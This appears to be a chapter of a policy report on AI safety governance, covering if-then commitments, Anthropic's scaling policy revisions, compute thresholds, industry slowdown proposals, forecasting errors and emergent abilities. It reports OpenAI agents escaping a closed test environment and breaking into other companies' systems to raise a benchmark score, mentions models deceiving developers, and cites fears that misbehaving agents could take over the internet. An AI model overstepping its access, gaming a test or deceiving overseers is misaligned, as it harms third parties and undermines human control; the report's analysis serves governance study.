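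Ball now wants rules for AI companies as a whole, because individual models change too quickly. According to SmarterX's summary of his proposal, federal law would require each company to publish a safety plan, and government-certified private auditors would check whether the company followed it, including when it used AI to build better AI. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, asks where the auditors would come from. Few people outside the leading companies have the necessary experience, so the government would have to start training auditors before a dangerous model appeared to have enough of them in time.

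## The case for rules agreed now that apply when a threshold is reached

A government can prepare for a danger without yet restricting anyone, for example by training auditors before it needs them. Holden Karnofsky's if-then commitments extend this idea to rules. A company or government agrees to the rules now but applies them only when a model comes close to having a dangerous ability.

A complete commitment needs a threshold, a test that shows whether a model is near it, and a safeguard. It also needs a margin, so that the safeguard is due somewhat before the model reaches the threshold. Someone must have the authority to decide when the safeguard is due.

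### From a test result to a safeguard

Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment uses chemical and biological weapons as its main example. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and hardly any of them want to. Karnofsky worries about a model that could replace an expert adviser, because it would give that expertise to anyone with access. He sets the threshold at the point where the model's advice would give an attacker a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes the attacker has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

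Testing for this ability directly would be slow and dangerous, so testers start with much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If the model does worse than a person working without AI, it would probably make a poor adviser, and the company can carry on as before. Testers learn less from a good result, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so they then need harder tests. Karnofsky suggests having a human expert advise novices by chat, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. Testers can then put the novices' questions to the model and compare its answers with the expert's.

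Suppose the model does well on these questions too. They are still easier than helping someone make a weapon, so the model may not have reached the threshold. But a commitment with a margin requires the company to act once the tests suggest that the threshold is near. The company may then offer the model only in a form that reliably stops a determined user from getting such help. It must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Testers, perhaps from outside the company, try to trick the model into helping, and approve the protections only if their attempts fail. If the company cannot meet both conditions, it should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, Karnofsky writes, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

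At first, companies would make these decisions themselves. Karnofsky hoped that outside audits and formal standards would follow within one to two years, and that governments could then base laws on the commitments that had worked. He did not expect voluntary promises to be enough, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large profits.

### Which abilities need a threshold

Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six abilities that might need thresholds:

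- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of these kinds
- making professional persuasion, such as winning votes for a candidate, dramatically more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable, previously unknown software flaws
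- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also looked for threats whose safeguards are difficult to build. An advance commitment is most useful when the response takes a long time, since a company can add a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the risk seems plausible. Similarly, he was less concerned about fraud because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents, before the losses became too large.

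Karnofsky wanted each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. One example is testing whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but no practical test could show this, so he would have the company act as if the threat were real.

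### Why the idea appeals to both sides

Such a commitment can win support both from people who expect dangerous models, and therefore strong safeguards, soon and from people who think the danger is distant or imaginary, who expect it to cost little more than the tests. An article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, calls the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason.

It also points out that Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, academics who wanted AI policy to follow the evidence, had called for something similar, a blueprint that matches possible conditions to policy responses. The conditions could include a particular ability in a model or a harm that has already happened. Harm is a poor trigger for a rule against catastrophes, because the rule should prevent the first one. It works better for risks that build up through many small incidents, though Karnofsky thinks such risks are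 a bad fit for if-then commitments.

Agreeing on the rule in advance shortens the response time. Suppose again that AI ability rises by two points a year and becomes dangerous six points above the first warning sign, which gives three years of warning. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and companies then need two years to build the safeguard, a government that waits for the sign before it starts legislating will get the safeguard a year after AI becomes dangerous. If the law already exists when the sign appears, companies will have the safeguard ready with a year to spare.

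Companies still need their two years, so the margin has to cover the progress that models make in that time:

margin ≥ annual progress × years needed to build the safeguard

In this example, the safeguard must become due at least four points below the danger. If progress doubles to four points a year, that margin rises to eight points, but the first sign appears only six points below the danger, so the safeguard will be late even if everyone keeps the agreement. Companies can avoid this only by starting to build before the sign appears, which is why Karnofsky wants them to forecast when they will reach a threshold and plan their hiring and research around that date.

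Supporters of such commitments disagree about who should write them. Some would leave it to companies, and others would have governments set the thresholds. The Transformer article favoured a compromise in which the law requires each company to write its own commitments and keep them. It argued that competition would lead companies to break voluntary promises, but that nobody yet knew enough to put specific thresholds into law. California and New York have since required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. This approach leaves companies a lot of control over the thresholds.

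### Training compute as a legal trigger

A legal duty needs a trigger that officials can check. One candidate is the amount of computing power used in training, which a company can calculate before training starts. It is usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

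Computing power would determine only which companies have to test their models. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, and an independent evaluator would review the results. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, a government agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. Anthropic left the details open. One option would require the agency to go to court, and another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

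The main objection to compute thresholds is that they become outdated as AI methods improve. If one improvement in prompting or tools, of the kind that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained at the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may need less compute over time. It proposes that an agency review the criteria every year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Lowering the compute threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, because compute doesn't measure what a model can do.

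### What Anthropic did when its thresholds came near

Anthropic published the first detailed set of if-then commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set stricter safeguards for higher levels of AI ability. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

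The policy worked as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that its newest model would help people make biological weapons. Without waiting for proof, the company introduced the stricter safeguards, including software that blocks dangerous requests and answers.

The next thresholds were much harder to prepare for. Anthropic's staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from hackers working for states. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, saw no plausible way to secure the weights that well in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

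On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3 of the policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and made protection against state hackers a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a list of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It also did not want to stop while others continued. If it did, according to the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

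Karnofsky led the rewriting and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had once imagined a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. Instead, Anthropic could spend a long time unable to show whether a risk was low or high. A company that paused alone during that period would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could also have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

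Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have alerted the public in a way that a written report would not. They became more favourable on reflection, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because a little-noticed clause in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work.

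Anthropic therefore kept the commitment when the safeguard was manageable, but withdrew the promise to pause before having to keep it. The episode is a good reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also suggests the rule should bind competitors, since Anthropic's main argument for dropping the pause was that they would not pause.

### The difficulty of choosing thresholds years ahead

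Version 3 also dropped the policy's references to cyber operations, which the old version had listed only as something Anthropic was assessing. Six weeks later the company announced Mythos Preview, which is skilled at writing exploits. Karnofsky's December 2024 list had included this kind of ability, but Anthropic's main thresholds had not covered it.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had met this problem several times. If the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, the ones that mattered very little could take 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than company policies, which is why he had wanted transparency laws first and binding tests only once the risks were visible. He would leave stricter rules, like those for nuclear materials, until AI becomes dangerous enough to need them, but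 he wants governments to prepare now so that they can respond faster.

Amodei's approach avoids guessing, but governments may have to pass new laws each time a danger becomes clear. A law passed in advance could avoid some of that delay by creating an agency, testing duties and the power to block a release, and by letting the agency update the thresholds. Anthropic's June framework comes close to this.

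People who want to halt AI development have the opposite complaint, that companies ignore thresholds once they pass them. In an if-then commitment written in 2020, a natural trigger for a pause would have been a model that deceived its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close to it, and the critics argue that companies should behave as if they had made the commitment. This is weak as an accusation, because nobody made that commitment and it is easy to choose a trigger in hindsight. A threshold chosen in 2020 might also have been too low.

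The complaint is more convincing as a warning that people get used to abilities as they arrive. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Version 3 removed it and kept only a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July the company's definition also covered models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it now says adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. But it changed the definition while models were getting better at AI research, which is when outsiders would most want it to stay the same.

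### Proposals to slow the whole industry

If no company will pause alone, a commitment has to cover all the leading developers at once. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they wanted the American government to help develop the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they asked for the ability to brake if necessary, and adds that they disagree among themselves. Building these tools now would let governments respond faster, whatever threshold they later choose.

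A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Companies are evidently able to pause when they are alarmed enough. But OpenAI paused after an attack had happened, and an if-then commitment is meant to prompt action before one.

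The incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, the models were advanced enough to study, and AI was speeding up its own development. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

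He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democracies would also try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI laws also urged the companies to coordinate, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

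Others objected to the companies' role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown could help the leading company keep its lead. That is a reason for someone outside the industry to set the terms, though it does not make a slowdown wrong.

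In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing with audits, evaluators inside the companies, a general effort to pace development, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considered a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

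OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to an if-then commitment for the whole industry. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

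Such an agreement needs a common measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as described by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Testers take a text that the model has not seen, record the probability *p* that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next, and calculate

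loss = average of −log *p*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures its models on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring how their AI behaves.

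Developers can forecast perplexity, so they would know roughly when they would reach a limit, but not which dangerous skills a model would have then.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised two further objections. Each company measures perplexity on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. The measure also leaves out what a model learns after pre-training. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index of ability and o1 scores 142.5. Kaplan expects that if an agreement limited only pre-training, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". He also wants evaluators inside the companies. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, so each company would measure its own distance from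 the limit.

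## How far language models outran forecasts in 2022 and 2023

A rule agreed in advance works best if companies and governments know roughly when models will reach the threshold. Events in 2022 and 2023 are a good test of whether anyone can predict this, because several groups had written down forecasts beforehand. In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model that could solve many competition math problems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Most forecasts of language models' abilities in this period were too low, some by a wide margin.

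### A contest to predict test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability for each range of scores, so Steinhardt could see how confident they were. Each test had a prize pool of $5,000, or about $80 per person.

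Two of the tests were for language models, and Steinhardt had helped create both. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, called MATH, which consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One problem is to find how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (seven). The model has to work out the answer without a list of options. The researchers gave several university students 20 of the problems each, with an hour to solve them and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

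The other test, MMLU, measures knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced it, with almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and elementary mathematics. In one question, a man has low blood calcium after surgeons remove his thyroid, and the test-taker must pick the damaged blood vessel that explains it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts in each subject would score about 90%.

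The forecasters' central predictions for June 2022 compare with the results as follows:

| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the range the forecasters had considered 90% likely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress and found their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprisingly high, but Minerva almost reached that score three years early. Progress was slower than predicted only on the test that used altered images. Steinhardt found this worrying because that test measures reliability, which matters for safety, while the others measure ability.

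The contest was flawed because its prizes were small and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had answered these questions himself, thought that a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would exceed 50% by 2026.

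### One paper, a day before the deadline

The whole rise in the best published MATH score came from one paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which announced Minerva on 29 June, one day before the deadline. If the contest had closed two days earlier, the best score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

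Google researchers started with PaLM, a general-purpose language model whose largest version scored 8.8% on MATH. They trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages about mathematics, keeping the formulas that the usual cleaning of web pages often removes. This raised the score to 33.6%. They then had the model write 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct ones agree, so this vote raised the score to 50.3%.

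Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested a model that OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%. Some of the apparent jump had therefore happened earlier, without anyone publishing a score. An official who relied on published results would have thought the best models could solve about 7% of the problems, when one already available to the public could solve almost three times as many.

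In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH if developers changed nothing but its size. Minerva passed 40% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that large gains would need new methods, and they were right that size alone would not be enough, but researchers found good enough methods within 15 months. One was to have the model write out its reasoning before answering, which had lowered scores when Hendrycks and colleagues tried it.

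### What AI researchers expected

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts give a broader picture because they cover many kinds of task. For the first, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay.

The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared the surveyed researchers' forecasts with what had happened by mid-2023. Of the dates he could check, six were too early and six too late. The researchers tended to overestimate robots and game-playing programs and underestimate language models. They thought AI would probably beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it had not. Alexander was most impressed that they had correctly predicted that AI would write high-school essays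 in 2023. But the survey's paper gives 2026 for essays, so that forecast may have been three years too late.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with almost identical questions. This time, by Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five of the milestones. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

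Some of this error had little to do with the speed of AI. The 2022 group expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although one had beaten a former champion in 2019. Alexander suspects that many people gave a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. If so, their predicted dates would get later as time passed. This partly happened, as the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

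*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In the 2022 survey the date had been 2060, only one year different from the 2016 result. The precise dates deserve little trust, because researchers gave 2116 when asked about every occupation instead of every task. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is more informative, since the wording of the question stayed the same. Forecasts that can change this much in a year are a poor basis for deciding that a law can wait a decade.

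### GPT-4 and the bar exam

By March 2023 GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the estimated score for experts. OpenAI also gave it exams written for people, including the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of candidates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had scored around the 10th percentile.

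Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the comparison overstated GPT-4's ranking because it relied on February sittings, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time candidates, and at about the 48th and the 15th among candidates who passed. GPT-4 was therefore closer to an average candidate than to a top one, though its predecessor would have failed. Its results also varied a lot between subjects, and OpenAI placed it in the bottom 5% in competitive programming.

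These were all gains in general ability. Experts did not think the models of 2023 could cause a catastrophe, and Anderljung and colleagues said so in the paper that called for regulating later models. Forecasters' underestimates of progress in school mathematics don't mean that AI is close to helping someone build a biological weapon. But dangerous skills can come from general improvements, as Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits did, so people who underestimate general improvement are likely to expect dangerous skills too late.

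### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

The forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put more work into their answers. Between June and October 2022, 169 people made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events.

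By mid-2025 the organisers could check the forecasts on 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the progress that models made on MATH and a 7.2% chance to their progress on MMLU, while experts had given 21.4% and 25%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

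The same people expected too much of green technology, so general caution about new technology does not explain these errors. The superforecasters' typical prediction was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Cotra, whose employer Open Philanthropy had funded Steinhardt's contest, pointed out in *Language models surprised us* (2023) that both groups also underestimated spending. They thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million, but developing a leading model already costs hundreds of millions. People who underestimate how much companies will spend will probably underestimate what the resulting models can do, even if they understand the technology well.

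The tournament's best short-term forecasters disagreed about long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. Having foreseen Minerva's results would therefore have been a reason to take someone's predictions of the next year's test scores seriously, but not to give extra weight to their views on catastrophe.

### Reasons to make less of the surprise

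Steinhardt's forecasts were much more accurate the following year. In July 2022 he spent an hour with his research group listing ways developers might improve on Minerva, such as a better method of choosing among its solutions. They also looked at how quickly scores had risen on older tests. For June 2023 he predicted 73% on MATH and 82% on MMLU, and the results were 69.6% and 86.4%. Both were well within the range he had thought likely. The combined forecast of users on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was slightly more accurate than his.

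Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score, with a central prediction of 72.5%. Steinhardt had calculated that a model combining the strengths of two existing models would score about 74%, so the forecasters had predicted less progress in a year than developers could have made by combining known methods. Two good forecasts are a short track record, but they suggest that people who follow the research closely could give governments useful warning.

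MATH may also be easier than the human scores suggest. In a comment on Cotra's article, Matthew Barnett wrote that he had looked through the problems and that many, perhaps most, needed only a standard method. He thought the students might have done badly because they had only an hour. This is a fair objection to the claim that Minerva was better at mathematics than most people. It is less of an excuse for the forecasters, because they only had to predict a score and could have looked at the same problems.

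Surprise depends on the forecaster as well as on the technology. Someone who expects no progress will find even slow progress surprising. People have also expected too much progress. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that users had done so. The record therefore shows that forecasts of language models were too low while those models were improving in many subjects at once, not that AI always beats expectations.

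### Have forecasters caught up?

A more recent survey asked 421 people to predict how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has reviewed their answers. Most respondents were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were much less likely than the forecasters of 2021 to underestimate AI.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
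|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were far better than those of 2021. They were almost exact on AI research and mathematics, and somewhat too high on software repair. The largest error was on Cybench, where the result was 20 percentage points higher than predicted. Epoch AI concludes from the forecasters' comments that some judged the test by how hard it looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well on such a test might also be good at real cyberattacks.

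The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, forecasters gave a 30% chance that the level would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did. A model could reach the high level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in a relevant field. Many forecasters had doubted that models would soon do this, and Epoch AI notes that a separate study of biological uplift found similar doubts among experts.

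One event with a 30% forecast doesn't prove the forecast wrong. OpenAI also decides the level itself, so people had to predict the company's caution as well as its models' abilities. Even so, a group that expected fast progress still underestimated it on both cybersecurity and weapons, where mistakes matter most. They also predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasters have become better at predicting test scores a year ahead, but they are not as good at predicting what follows from those scores.

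In July 2025 Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of problems harder than the rest of the test, and the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. The rise took 14 months, less time than most legislatures need to pass a major law. Tier 4 did not exist when the 421 people made their predictions, so its scores show how quickly models improved, not that a forecast failed.

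## How gradual progress can produce a sudden change in ability

A model can improve steadily at every part of a task and still fail the whole task nearly every time, then begin to succeed over a few months. The rapid rise in scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems could therefore have happened without any sudden change inside the models. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common such jumps are and whether anyone could predict them.

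### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of particular skills appearing abruptly even though a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, falls smoothly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, and the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. DeepMind's model Gopher did little better than guessing on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, but scored 60% at 280 billion.

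Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance to predicting the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. Loss is an average over an enormous range of text. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at them to mastering them with hardly any effect on its loss.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it just by extending the smaller models' results. One example is a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. Google's PaLM beat chance, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters. Anyone who had seen only the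 GPT-3 and Chinchilla results could reasonably have concluded that making models larger would never help.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. The usual test of addition gives a point only if the whole answer is right. When they gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its progress looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for close answers.

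Later research has made some jumps easier to predict. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that if they fine-tuned small models on a task, the jump appeared at a smaller size. They could then predict whether the jump would happen in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing power. At the rate development costs have been rising, this method might give a developer about a year's notice, but only if the developer already knows which task to test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed published attempts to predict task scores from smaller models and found that scores followed a predictable pattern in only 39% of cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also treats many jumps as hard to predict by extrapolation.

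Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a different scoring method can reveal steady progress behind an apparent jump in ability. But it is much harder to choose that method before the jump, when nobody knows which ability will matter.

### When a near miss does no harm

Partial credit makes sense for arithmetic, but an attacker may get nothing for coming close. An exploit that fails at its last step leaves the attacker outside the system. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model completes each one with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole attempt. Then

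chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ

For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

In an attack where all 20 steps must succeed, improving from 80% to 90% on each step adds 11 percentage points to the chance of finishing. The smaller improvement from 95% to 99% adds 46 points. During that second improvement, a tester who scores each step sees a good model become slightly better, while a tester who counts completed attacks sees a model that usually failed start to succeed most of the time. Both descriptions are accurate, so the argument about scoring does not settle whether a model could become dangerous suddenly.

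If testers know the steps of an attack and can measure each one separately, they can see the danger growing while completed attacks are still rare. Waiting for the first completed attack would lose them most of that warning time.

The formula assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices every failed step and can try that step once more. A model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a step would complete each step with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and its chance of finishing all 20 would rise from 1% to 44%. A model that learns to check its work could therefore become far more capable even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

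The other assumption is that mistakes on different steps are independent. In practice, a model is better at some tasks than others. If it never fails a step on half its tasks and succeeds on 80% of steps on the other half, it averages 90% per step but finishes about 51% of the tasks, not the 12% that the formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate success, because a single step that the model cannot do makes the whole task impossible, however good the model is at the rest. If a new tool or a human helper then handles that step, the ability appears at once.

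OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how well the company's AI agents do research tasks without help, provides figures for a rough check of the formula. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If mistakes were independent and any one of them caused failure, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%. The agents' 35% is well above that, perhaps because they recover from mistakes or because researchers gave them long tasks that suited them. AI's abilities may therefore improve less abruptly than the formula suggests, but agents may also become able to do long tasks sooner.

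Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 12% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Retrying helps someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer more than someone whose failures would alert the victim.

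Some harms grow gradually with ability. A slightly more convincing phishing message fools slightly more people, so losses should rise slowly enough for banks and police to react. The danger of a sudden change is greatest where an attacker must complete every step in a long chain of actions, as with a difficult cyberattack or a biological weapon.

### Measuring progress by the length of a task

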